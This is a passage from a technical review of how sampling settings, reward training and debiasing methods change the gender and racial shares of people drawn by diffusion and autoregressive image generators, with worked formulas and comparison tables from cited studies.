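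Searching for a suitable α requires many test pictures for each prompt. An alternative generates only ten and estimates α from similar prompts, but a wrong estimate can push the shares in the wrong direction. In Stable Diffusion 3, the range was 9.9 points with ordinary guidance, 8.6 with the estimate and 7.8 with the full search. Shares also drift in models fine-tuned for fairness at one scale. In one such version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, StayFair reduced the range from 19.3 points to 9.4.

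Race is harder to correct because there are more than two groups. For four racial groups in Stable Diffusion 3, the range fell only from 20.2 to 16.0 points. Guidance didn't always favour the largest group. That group gained share in pictures of authors but lost share in pictures of singers and scientists, and two groups gained share in pictures of photographers. This fits the formula, because a group can make up half the pictures for a role and still lose share if it makes up 70% of the pictures generated without a prompt.

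In an outside audit, *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) also found that StayFair left much of the skew in place. They examined three prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and allowed a deviation of at most 10 points from an even split at any audited scale. They trained a small transformer to predict how CLIP's gender score changes during generation, which was about 19 times faster than generating the pictures. The ranges in the table are the audit's margins of error.

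| Prompt | Largest deviation, ordinary guidance | Largest deviation, StayFair | Result with StayFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 37–47 points | 16–26 points | over the limit |
| Librarian | 41–51 points | 34–44 points | over the limit |
| Scientist | 7–17 points | 4–14 points | inconclusive |

The small transformer's predictions were within normal sampling variation in 18 of 24 test cases, so the audit is a reasonable check but not an exact measurement. StayFair helped a great deal with lawyers but little with librarians, probably because librarians came out as women at every scale, which is model bias that StayFair isn't designed to remove.

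### Step count and added noise

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, tested other settings as well as guidance. They trained small diffusion models on coloured digits and on a set of faces in which 95% of the young people were women and 95% of the old people were men. They also used Stable Diffusion 2.1 with one prompt, "A portrait photo of a lawyer". They measured the share of pictures that followed the expected association, such as a male lawyer or a digit on its usual background colour.

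In the small models, the majority group's share rose with the guidance scale. It could fall below the group's share of the training data when guidance was weak and there were few steps, and it exceeded that level when guidance was strong. But guidance could also weaken an association. In one dataset, the digit 9 usually had a grey background, and grey is close to the average of all the colours used. Strong guidance pushed pictures away from that average, and the grey nines disappeared. This is consistent with the formula, which amplifies whatever distinguishes a category from the rest of the data.

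Taking more steps also increased the skew. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of men among lawyers rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased from 6 to 250, so the share of women fell by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. Roos and colleagues used several hundred to several thousand pictures for each setting, so sampling error can't explain a change of this size. The pictures' scores from a network that predicts human preferences improved at first but soon levelled off, while the share of men kept rising.

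Roos and colleagues suggest that a sampler taking few steps makes larger numerical errors early on, which can push an image towards a rarer result, and that later steps repair the image without undoing that shift. Results from their smaller models only partly support this. In those models, the number of steps made a difference only when the sampler added fresh noise, but in Stable Diffusion it made a difference even with a sampler that added none. The result for lawyers comes from one occupation in one model, so it can't give a general figure for how much skew each extra step adds.

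On the coloured digits, more fresh noise produced more of the expected colours. The result held for a second sampler and for digits with two background colours. The researchers had expected added noise to have the opposite effect, because random deviations might lead the program to rare pictures that it would otherwise miss. Their revised explanation is that most paths from noise to image lead to the common result, so a random jump is likely to land on one of them.

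Rare colours switching to the common one can't fully explain the increase, because pictures also switch the other way. Suppose 90% of pictures have the common colour, and noise makes the program choose every colour again with the same probabilities. Each rare picture is more likely to switch than each common one, but there are nine times as many common pictures, so equal numbers switch each way. With a perfect network, small steps and no guidance, added noise leaves the distribution unchanged. An increase beyond the training data's share must therefore come from errors in the network's predictions or in the steps. Adding noise repeatedly gives these errors more chances to accumulate. An appendix to the paper still recommends adding noise early to reduce bias, contrary to the paper's own measurements.

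The timing of the noise also mattered. On a scale up to 80, noise added above level 40 or below level 5 had almost no effect on the colours. Above 40 the model had probably not settled the colour yet, and below 5 only details remained. In the examples Roos and colleagues examined, the final colour could often be guessed from about level 15. Levels 5 to 40 correspond to about 0.83 to 0.98 on the flow-matching scale, where 1 is pure noise. This range falls early in generation, as it did for gender in the test on laboratory technicians. But Roos and colleagues located this range only for coloured digits, and background colour is a much simpler feature than a person's gender.

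*DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that distilled models, which need only a handful of steps, were not consistently less skewed than their slower originals. It compared them on 32 occupations, with 64 pictures for each. Gender skew was 7.0 points higher in SDXL Turbo than in the original SDXL. It was practically unchanged in two other fast versions of SDXL, LCM and Lightning, and 2.6 points lower in an LCM version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. SDXL Turbo also changed the mix of skin tones most.

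The distillation method seems to matter more than the number of steps. Yin and colleagues mainly studied object colours. SDXL Turbo's colours differed from the original model's by similar amounts with one, two and four steps. Another fast model, DMD2, changed colours in nearly the same way as raising the original model's guidance scale to about 15. Distillation can apparently build strong guidance into a model's weights, where a user can't turn it down. Yin and colleagues didn't report whether DMD2 also showed the change in gender shares that such guidance might cause.

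### Temperature and truncation

Autoregressive models have two further settings that control randomness. Temperature, T, divides every token's score before the program converts the scores into probabilities, which is equivalent to

p_T(z) ∝ p(z)^(1/T)

A temperature below 1 favours the likely options, and at 0 the program always takes the most likely one. Suppose that one token decides whether the picture shows a man or a woman, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. At T = 0.5 the program squares both, giving 0.49 and 0.09, so about 84% of the pictures show men. Guidance at w = 2 with a balanced null prompt has the same effect on that token. But a low temperature always favours the more likely option, while guidance favours the option whose probability the prompt raises.

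Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either can remove a group that is common overall but varied in appearance. Suppose two tokens with a probability of 35% each lead to pictures of men, and 30 tokens with 1% each lead to pictures of women. Top-k sampling with k = 10 keeps both tokens for men but only eight of the 30 for women. Men's share rises from 70% to 0.70 / 0.78, or about 90%. Real image codebooks have thousands of entries, so the minority's probability could easily be spread this thinly.

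Image quality limits how far developers can adjust these settings. Language models often choose among the top 5 to 50 words, but according to *Hawk* (2025), image models generally produce better and more detailed pictures with a larger k. *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* says developers rarely use top-p sampling or change the temperature in image models because this badly harms either realism or the match with the prompt. Guidance is therefore probably the setting most likely to change group shares in autoregressive models too.

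No published study appears to have measured how guidance, temperature or truncation changes group shares in an autoregressive image model. The 84% and 90% above are calculations, and the evidence on guidance from Kim and colleagues comes only from diffusion models. An autoregressive model may respond more strongly or more weakly, depending on how many tokens determine a person's gender and on the shares of men and women in the images it generates without a prompt.

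The closest measurements come from language models. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which temperature, top-k and top-p changed the bias scores of autoregressive language models. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) examined LLaDA and Dream, two language models that fill in masked words much as masked-token image models fill in patches. It compared the probabilities the models assigned to different groups with how often those groups appeared in the finished text. In this comparison, a slope of 1 means the text follows the probabilities, and a higher slope means it exaggerates them.

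When LLaDA and Dream filled in two words at a time at T = 1, a rule that considered the drawn identity word when choosing which words to keep gave slopes of 1.73 and 1.87, respectively. A rule that ignored that word gave slopes of 0.76 and 0.72. Keeping the most confident guesses can therefore make a skew worse in practice, as the earlier example with short and long hair suggested for images. But the second rule often damaged the text, and most of LLaDA's outputs contained stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. Another method kept LLaDA's slope between 1.02 and 1.04 at every temperature tested, so low-temperature sampling doesn't have to increase skew. Nobody seems to have tried an equivalent method on image tokens.

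## How further training changes who appears in the pictures

Unlike sampling settings, further training changes a model's weights, and most of the models people use have had some. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, note that most open models on the public leaderboard LMArena have had some training towards pictures people prefer. Developers often begin by fine-tuning a model on a small set of attractive images. The model then generates pictures, another network scores them, and the developers train the model towards higher scores. Neither stage aims to match the original training data, so either can change how often each group appears in the pictures.

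### Fine-tuning on attractive images

Fine-tuning can keep the ordinary loss and change only the examples, which moves the model towards the proportions in the selected set. Developers select images with software such as the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which gives each image a single score for attractiveness. Stable Diffusion's developers used it to help choose training images. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited the predictor on about 1.2 billion LAION images. According to Xu's (2026) summary of the audit in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, a common cut-off score kept a disproportionate number of images whose captions mention women and removed a disproportionate number whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people.

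Suppose that 6% of the pictures of women and 4% of the pictures of men pass such a filter. A 25% share of women among engineers then becomes 33%, and a 90% share among nurses becomes 93%. The filter weakens the stereotype about engineers but strengthens the one about nurses. Such opposite effects can cancel out in an average, which may be why extra training on selected images didn't raise Stable Diffusion 1.5's average gender amplification.

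### Training on scores

A reward model takes a picture, usually with its prompt, and outputs a score. PickScore learned from people who chose between two pictures for the same prompt, and ImageReward and the HPS series learned from people who ranked several. Some training methods trace the score back through the reward model to find which changes to the pixels would raise it. Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, needs only the scores themselves, so any program that can rate a finished picture can supply the reward. It repeats four steps:

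1. The model generates a group of pictures for one prompt.
2. The reward model scores each picture, giving R₁, R₂ and so on.
3. The program calculates each picture's advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the choices behind pictures with a positive advantage become more probable and those behind pictures with a negative advantage become less probable.

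If four pictures of engineers score 22, 21, 21 and 20, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the last picture shows the only woman, the update makes pictures like it rarer, whether or not her gender caused the low score. Scores of 21.01, 21.00, 21.00 and 20.99 would give the same advantages, because the program divides by the spread. If a reward model scores certain faces slightly higher, that small difference can therefore have a large effect when the pictures are otherwise equally good.

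The update maximises

J = average of min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A] − β × KL

where ρ is the probability of a choice under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the picture. The clip function limits ρ to a narrow range. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a good token from 30% to 36% improves J, but raising it further brings no extra gain in that round. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and β sets how heavily the program penalises that movement.

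### From tokens to denoising steps

GRPO can be applied directly to autoregressive models because they calculate a probability for every token they generate. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied it to LlamaGen in *AR-GRPO*, generating eight pictures per prompt. Their reward combined CLIP and HPSv2 scores with ratings of technical quality and realism from two other networks. Each picture gets one total score, and every token in it gets the same advantage. If a picture of a man scores well because of its lighting, the tokens that made him look like a man also become more probable.

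Flow-matching models need a change first. Their usual sampler adds no fresh noise, so each latent leads to exactly one next latent and there is no probability to compare. The Flow-GRPO method, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *DiverseGRPO*, makes each step random:

x_{t+Δt} = x_t + [v + (σ_t² / 2t) × (x_t + (1 − t)v)] × Δt + σ_t √|Δt| × ε

Here v is the predicted velocity, ε is fresh noise and σ_t sets its strength. Time runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0, so Δt is negative. x_t + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the noise in the latent. The step removes slightly more of that noise than usual to offset the fresh noise, and in theory the distribution of images at each noise level stays the same. The next latent is now drawn from a bell curve, and ρ compares its probability density under the new and old weights.

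### Why variety shrinks

Reward models judge pictures one at a time, so they can't reward a model for producing a varied set. Liu and colleagues describe the result with an equation from evolutionary theory. If w_k is the share of pictures of kind k, r_k their average score and r̄ the average score of all pictures, then during training

dw_k/dt = w_k × (r_k − r̄)

Further training increases the share of each kind of picture that scores above average until only the highest-scoring kind remains, even if the training data contains no stereotype. If two kinds start at 50% each and one scores 0.1 higher, its share grows to 73% after 10 units of training time and 95% after 30.

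The KL penalty can stop this process early. If all pictures of the same kind get the same score, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies each kind's original share by e^(r/β), where r is its score and β is the penalty's weight, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. When two kinds' scores differ by β, a 50:50 split settles at 73:27. But in diffusion models the penalty is weakest in the early steps, because the penalty at each step is divided by the amount of noise added at that step, which is largest early on. Liu and colleagues found that the first third of the denoising steps accounted for about 66% of the variety among pictures. The few experiments on when gender forms also point to the early steps, so the penalty may protect group shares poorly.

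DiverseGRPO changes both the reward and the penalty. It groups the pictures for a prompt by visual similarity and gives each one a bonus of √(N/n), where N is the number of pictures and n is the size of its group. In a batch of 16, a picture unlike all the others gets a bonus of 4, while each of the other 15 gets 1.03 if they form one group. DiverseGRPO also applies a stronger penalty to the first four steps and none to the rest. The table compares it with Flow-GRPO on two measures. DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of similarity, measures how different the pictures are from one another, and FID measures how far they have moved from the original model's pictures.

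| Model and reward | Variety, Flow-GRPO | Variety, DiverseGRPO | FID from original, Flow-GRPO | FID from original, DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 56.2 | 43.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 34.0 | 29.8 |

Variety rose by 14 to 19% at similar quality scores. But Liu and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty, which probably made the method's loss of variety worse. They show sets of nearly identical faces but don't count demographic groups. Their bonus responds to any visual difference, so a model could get the bonus for new camera angles while still drawing only men.

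Reward training also makes autoregressive models' images less varied. Yuan and colleagues measured recall, the fraction of real photographs that resemble something the model generates. In the smallest LlamaGen, which generates images from ImageNet categories, recall fell from 0.46 to 0.40 with the KL penalty and to 0.32 without it. In the version that takes written prompts, entropy fell too, which means its draws became more predictable. The loss of variety therefore comes from the reward training, not from diffusion, although nobody has compared its size in the two families under equal conditions.

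### Which faces score highly

Reward models give some kinds of faces higher scores than others. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces that they believed were all AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, people ranked the faces they found more attractive as better images. The researchers then edited 40 facial features one at a time. In four of five preference models, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, from 0.49 to 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, where the correlation was 0.30 and the instructions to annotators had placed the least emphasis on personal taste.

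Training on such scores changed who appeared in the pictures. Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model that generates only faces, using PickScore and a method other than GRPO. They compared 1,000 pictures made from the same starting noise before and after fine-tuning. The faces became younger and more feminine, and many non-White faces became White.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, found a stronger racial shift without changing any of the model's weights. They searched for starting noise that made a one-step diffusion model draw, for example, an Asian woman for "A photo of a doctor", then adjusted the noise to raise the reward. Among pictures that began with a non-White person, 89.2% ended with a White person when HPS supplied the reward, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Part of this shift could be the model returning to its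 usual output from an unusual starting point. But when the researchers adjusted the noise to lower the reward, most pictures of non-White people still showed a non-White person, so the reward scores must also have contributed.

Whether the pictures shift towards men or women depends on the prompt and the reward model. Under ImageReward, more than 39% of the women in Abdel Magid and colleagues' pictures became men. Mannering and colleagues used HPSv2.1 on 100 pictures for each of three prompts, which asked for a face, an attractive face and an unattractive face. Of these 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 changed the other way. For occupations, reward models tended to give higher scores to pictures showing the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States. PickScore also sexualised women more than men, raising the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as unsuitable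 for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

The effect of skin lightness alone seems too weak to explain the racial shift. Xu lightened and darkened only the skin in existing pictures. On generated faces, the LAION predictor's scores strongly favoured darker skin. On 210 real photographs this effect almost disappeared, and the predictor mainly gave lower scores to any change from the original. When Xu kept the highest-scoring of four versions of each real photograph, selecting by PickScore led to slightly darker skin and selecting by HPSv2 to slightly lighter skin. Race also shows in hair and facial features, which the experiment didn't alter.

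Some of these preferences come from the people whose choices trained the reward models. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnic biases from preference datasets into the reward models' scores. Mannering and colleagues also tested a correction that subtracts the part of a score that attractiveness predicts. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 scores from 0.33 to 0.09. They didn't train an image model on the corrected scores.

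### Training towards chosen shares

Developers can also use further training to reduce skew. Shen and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a diffusion model to show groups in chosen proportions, using a classifier to check who appears in its pictures. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes this as effective but expensive.

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, avoids gradual training. It changes the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values for cross-attention. If W₀ is the original matrix, c the vector for a phrase and v* the output wanted for it, the new matrix W minimises

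Σ ‖Wc − v*‖² over the phrases to edit + Σ ‖Wc − W₀c‖² over the phrases to preserve

This is a least-squares problem, so matrix algebra gives the answer in one calculation. To debias "doctor", the program moves v* towards the outputs for groups that appear too rarely. The edit can also change other parts of the picture. Park and colleagues show that for "face of successful man with his house", UCE and another method produced more pictures of Black and Indian men but with poorer houses, a change that counting faces would miss.

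Fair-GRPO, which Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced in *HoloFair*, replaces the quality score with a reward for balance. The model generates N = 20 pictures for a prompt, and a classifier labels gender, age and race. A picture in group k, which has N_k members, gets

r = log[(N − N_k) / N_k]

With 16 men and 4 women, each picture of a man gets a reward of −1.39 and each picture of a woman gets +1.39. With 10 of each, every picture gets zero. For age and race, which have more than two groups, the program subtracts the average reward over the groups so that an even split gives zero. It adds the three rewards, and GRPO uses the total to train the model. Unlike an ordinary reward, this one depends on the other pictures in the set, so the reward for a kind of picture falls as that kind becomes more common.

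Chen and colleagues measure fairness with normalised entropy, which is 1 for equal shares and 0 when only one group appears:

h = −Σ p_k log p_k / log K

Here p_k is the share of group k and K is the number of groups. A 90:10 gender split scores 0.47 and an 80:20 split scores 0.72. The score for each prompt type is the geometric mean of its gender, age and race scores. Intrinsic diversity (ID) is this mean for neutral prompts about a person. CA is the tenth percentile of this mean over nine trait words, such as "aggressive" and "successful", so it falls between the scores of the worst and second-worst words. The overall score, MGBI, is √(ID × CA). For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, MGBI rose from √(0.732 × 0.371) = 0.521 to √(0.822 × 0.558) = 0.677.

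| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | MGBI | CLIP prompt match | Aesthetic score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.521 | 0.229 | 5.79 | 143.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on demographically varied faces | 0.619 | 0.219 | 5.34 | 140.2 |
| UCE | 0.577 | 0.231 | 5.78 | 137.3 |
| Fair-GRPO | 0.677 | 0.232 | 5.76 | 135.1 |

Image quality seems to drop only slightly. The aesthetic score fell by about 0.03, more than the 0.0019 given in the paper's text but far less than with ordinary fine-tuning. However, the score comes from a predictor trained on LAION's ratings, so it could change merely because different people appear. FID improved, but that doesn't prove the pictures are more realistic. The reference photographs come largely from datasets chosen for demographic balance, so a more balanced set of pictures would match them better at the same quality.

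The overall score also hides some failures. With two genders, entropy converts directly into the share of whichever gender dominates:

| Trait in the prompt | Dominant gender before | Dominant gender after Fair-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| aggressive | 99.5% | 91% |
| intelligent | 97.5% | 91% |
| compassionate | 87.5% | 78.5% |
| poor | 85% | 73% |
| professional | 73% | 79% |
| successful | 92% | 94.5% |
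| trustworthy | 57% | 63.5% |

Fair-GRPO training improved gender balance for six of the nine traits and worsened it for "professional", "successful" and "trustworthy". Even after training, nine in ten people drawn as "intelligent" have the same apparent gender. The same classifier supplies both the reward and the final score, so the test couldn't show whether the model had learned to exploit the classifier's errors. Because Fair-GRPO balances gender, age and race separately, a model could get a perfect score while drawing every Black person as a man, as long as the other groups included enough women to balance the total.

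### What carries over to token models

UCE needs separate cross-attention layers, which some autoregressive models lack. LlamaGen, for example, instead places the encoded prompt at the start of the token sequence. Other methods depend on a U-Net's internal features or on noisy latents. Chen and colleagues found that even among diffusion models, many methods built for Stable Diffusion 1.5 couldn't be transferred directly to version 3.5, which uses a transformer.

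Ordinary fine-tuning on balanced images works with either family's loss. Fair-GRPO's reward should also work for autoregressive models, since it uses only finished pictures. Researchers could add it to AR-GRPO, the training loop that Yuan and colleagues built for LlamaGen, without first having to make the sampler random. Yuan and colleagues trained only for quality and prompt match, and they didn't count demographic groups in their tests. The closest attempt at debiasing is balanced preference training of VILA-U, a unified model that generates image tokens.

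### The dispute over equal shares

Most of these methods aim for equal shares by default, which is the wrong target for some prompts. Pictures of a medieval pope, for example, should match the historical record. With the age bands that Chen and colleagues use, equal shares would make a third of footballers at least 60 years old. For race, the target depends on how researchers draw the categories. Fair-GRPO combines Middle Eastern and Latino people into one group called "Others", with a target of 20%. Its five categories are based on the seven in the FairFace dataset, where equal shares would give these two groups a combined two sevenths, or 29%.

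The target can be changed. For a desired share p_k, Chen and colleagues replace the reward with log(N × p_k / N_k). If the target is 30% women and 4 of 20 pictures show women, each of those 4 gets a reward of log(6/4) = 0.41, and each of the 16 pictures of men gets log(14/16) = −0.13. They didn't report an experiment with unequal targets. Park and colleagues' own method draws a group at random for each picture and adds that group's features to the person through cross-attention, so a user can change how often the method draws each group.

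d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, also set the shares during generation. Short sentences describe the groups, and a small network estimates from the denoiser's internal features how well each unfinished picture fits each sentence. If the target is 30% women in a batch of ten, the program assigns three pictures to "woman" and seven to "man", choosing the assignment that fits the unfinished pictures best. It then steers each picture towards its group and reconsiders the assignment at every step.

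Making a target adjustable leaves open who should choose it. Workforce figures suit a prompt about nurses in a particular country, but no such figures exist for intelligent people, and for traits like that equal shares are easier to defend. Without a target, training on appeal still moves the shares towards whichever faces the reward model scores highest. A target trained into the weights affects everyone who uses the model, including someone who asks for a pope, and its shares can still change with the guidance scale. A target set during generation can vary by prompt, but someone then has to decide which prompts should have one.

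## Direct comparisons of stereotyping in open models

Researchers have compared the people in pictures from autoregressive and diffusion models at least three times. In 2022 and 2023, small autoregressive models were less skewed than diffusion models. In 2025, newer autoregressive models were more skewed than diffusion models. None of these comparisons used two models trained on the same images and captions, so something other than the generation method could explain each result.

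### Two early comparisons

Cho and colleagues compared minDALL-E, an autoregressive model with 1.3 billion parameters, with two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Karlo. They wrote neutral prompts for 83 professions, such as "a person who works as a nurse", and generated nine pictures for each. The average gender MAD, which can range from 0 to 0.5, was 0.198 for minDALL-E, 0.355 for Karlo and 0.362 for Stable Diffusion. The next table counts the professions by how their nine pictures divided between men and women. The second column shows the counts expected by chance from a model with no skew.

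| Split of the nine pictures | No skew (expected) | minDALL-E | Karlo | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 41 | 28 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 to 3 | 27 | 22 | 13 | 13 |
| 7 to 2 | 12 | 19 | 15 | 13 |
| 8 to 1 | 3 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| 9 to 0 | 0 | 3 | 33 | 41 |

Stable Diffusion drew only one gender in about half of the professions. minDALL-E did so in three (architect, judge and plumber, all men).

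The overall share of men does not show this difference, since men made up 62% of the people in minDALL-E's pictures and 61% of those in Karlo's. Karlo drew nine women each for "nurse", "secretary" and "library assistant", and nine men each for "engineer" and "computer programmer". minDALL-E drew five men and four women as library assistants, and four men and five women as programmers.

Skin tone scores were almost the same for all three models, between 0.169 and 0.171 out of a possible 0.18. Nearly all the people were measured as having skin near the middle of the ten-tone scale, though the measuring method may have caused some of this clustering. On 78 of Stable Diffusion's pictures, the method's estimates differed from those of trained annotators by 2.25 tones on average, and only a quarter were within one tone.

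minDALL-E was no less stereotyped in how it dressed people. When the prompts named a gender, BLIP-2 found suits on 39% of minDALL-E's men and 12% of its women. The figures were 35% and 19% for Stable Diffusion, and 27% and 16% for Karlo.

A year later, Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) published a broader evaluation, *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, in which they tested 26 models on 12 qualities, including bias. Their benchmark, HEIM, covered 21 diffusion models, four autoregressive models and one of an older type. To measure demographic stereotypes, they used 28 prompts, 13 with an occupation and 15 with a description such as "poor", and generated eight pictures for each. They reported win rates, the chance that a model does better than another picked at random. A win rate of 1 for gender means that a model was less skewed than all the others.

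| Model | Family | Parameters | Gender | Skin tone | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minDALL-E | autoregressive | 1.3 billion | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| DALL-E mini | autoregressive | 0.4 billion | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| CogView2 | autoregressive | 6 billion | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| DALL-E mega | autoregressive | 2.6 billion | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Safe Stable Diffusion, strong | diffusion | 1 billion | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
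| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | diffusion | 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| DeepFloyd IF Medium | diffusion | 0.4 billion | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| DeepFloyd IF X-Large | diffusion | 4.3 billion | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| DALL-E 2 | diffusion | 3.5 billion | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Dreamlike Diffusion 1.0 | diffusion | 1 billion | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Lee and colleagues concluded that minDALL-E was the least biased model overall. The four autoregressive models had average win rates of 0.86 for gender and 0.73 for skin tone, while the diffusion models averaged 0.44 for both.

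The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. Sixteen of the 21 diffusion models are versions of Stable Diffusion or systems built on it, so they aren't independent examples of diffusion. Win rates show only the order of the models, and two models with nearly equal skew can have quite different ranks. With eight pictures for each of 28 prompts, even a perfectly balanced model's score would vary by about 0.04 either way between runs.

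In two series of models, the larger version had lower win rates on both kinds of bias. DALL-E mega did worse than the much smaller DALL-E mini, and DeepFloyd IF X-Large did worse than the Medium version. CogView2, the largest autoregressive model, did better than DALL-E mega, so size doesn't explain the whole ranking. But CogView2 and minDALL-E matched their prompts poorly, so limited ability may account for some of their low skew.

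### The reversal in 2025

Liu and colleagues compared six newer, unified multimodal models with Stable Diffusion, generating 160 pictures for each of 50 occupations. Gender RD was between 0.83 and 0.90 for the unified models and 0.67 for Stable Diffusion. Show-o fills in masked tokens, so it isn't purely autoregressive, but its score of 0.85 falls within the range of the other five.

RD is twice MAD for two genders, so halving the scores from Liu and colleagues puts them on the same scale as those from Cho and colleagues. The last column shows the average share of whichever gender dominates an occupation.

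| Comparison | Model | Family | Gender MAD | Dominant gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | minDALL-E | autoregressive | 0.198 | 69.8% |
| Cho and colleagues | Karlo | diffusion | 0.355 | 85.5% |
| Cho and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | diffusion | 0.362 | 86.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | diffusion | 0.335 | 83.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Emu3 | autoregressive | 0.415 | 91.5% |
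| Liu and colleagues | TokenFlow | autoregressive | 0.420 | 92.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Show-o | masked tokens | 0.425 | 92.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Janus | autoregressive | 0.435 | 93.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | VILA-U | autoregressive | 0.445 | 94.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Janus-Pro | autoregressive | 0.450 | 95.0% |

Stable Diffusion scored about the same in both studies, even though they used different prompts and classifiers. The results reversed because the newer autoregressive models were far more skewed than minDALL-E. Janus scored more than twice as high as minDALL-E, although both have 1.3 billion parameters, codebooks of 16,384 entries and tokenisers that downsample by a factor of 16. Their scores differ by 0.24, which is more than any gap between the autoregressive and diffusion families within either study.

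Liu and colleagues probably took the Stable Diffusion figures from earlier work, because the scores for gender, race and the two combined are identical to those in Shen and colleagues' *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023), which tested version 1.5. The comparison is still reasonable because Liu and colleagues used the same test occupations and classifier. Shen and colleagues generated only 60 pictures per occupation to measure gender bias, but the smaller batch makes almost no difference at this level of skew.

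Race scores were closer, at 0.42 for Stable Diffusion and 0.42 to 0.48 for the unified models. The maximum for four groups is 0.5, which leaves little room for the scores to differ. If the three smaller groups had equal shares, a score of 0.42 would mean that the largest group made up 88% of the pictures, and 0.48 would mean 97%. Shen and colleagues' classifier also puts White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one class, so a mix of these groups would count as completely skewed.

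### Unclear faces and small samples

Having only nine pictures per profession can't explain why minDALL-E scores lower than Stable Diffusion. Chance inflates the scores of balanced models most. With samples this small, a perfectly balanced model would average a MAD of about 0.137, so much of minDALL-E's 0.198 could be chance. If each model had the same true split in every profession, minDALL-E's score would correspond to a split of about 67:33 and Stable Diffusion's to about 86:14. These splits have MADs of 0.17 and 0.36, so correcting for sample size slightly widens the gap.

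Unclear faces are harder to rule out as an explanation for minDALL-E's lower score. BLIP-2 had to answer "male" or "female" for each picture, and random answers about distorted faces would pull the shares towards 50%. If minDALL-E's true split were 86:14, like Stable Diffusion's, BLIP-2 would have had to answer at random for about half of the faces to produce a score of 0.198.

The counts for individual professions are compatible with this. Suppose 41 professions had pictures of only one gender, as in Stable Diffusion, and BLIP-2 labeled half of the faces at random. Each picture would then have a 75% chance of receiving the correct label, and all nine labels would agree in about 8% of these professions, or about three, which is the number observed for minDALL-E.

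A human check found BLIP-2 to be 99.2% accurate, but the reviewer skipped any picture whose gender wasn't reasonably clear, so the check left out the unclear faces that matter here. The clothing results suggest that the pictures weren't that hard to read. If BLIP-2 had been guessing on half of them, minDALL-E would probably not have shown a larger gap between men and women in suits than Stable Diffusion. However, clothing can survive distortion better than a face. Cho and colleagues also generated pictures for prompts such as "a woman who works as an engineer". The share of these that BLIP-2 labels as women would give a much better estimate of its error rate.

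HEIM's results are more vulnerable to this problem because it used CLIP to label the pictures. When Cho and colleagues tested one version of CLIP on a dataset of real faces, it identified gender correctly in only 66% of cases, compared with 82% for BLIP-2. HEIM also compared skin pixels directly with the ten reference tones, and a similar method was off by about three tones on average in Cho and colleagues' tests.

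In the study by Liu and colleagues, blurred faces would make the unified models seem less skewed, so blurring can't explain why these models scored higher than Stable Diffusion.

### Data, guidance and fine-tuning

minDALL-E's developers trained it on about 15 million image-text pairs from two public datasets, Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M. Stable Diffusion's developers used LAION. Karlo learned from 115 million pairs, including those same two datasets, so minDALL-E and Karlo share some of their data. But most of Karlo's pictures came from another collection, COYO, and different captions could change its gender associations. The two diffusion models also rely on CLIP to process prompts, whereas minDALL-E's transformer reads the text itself.

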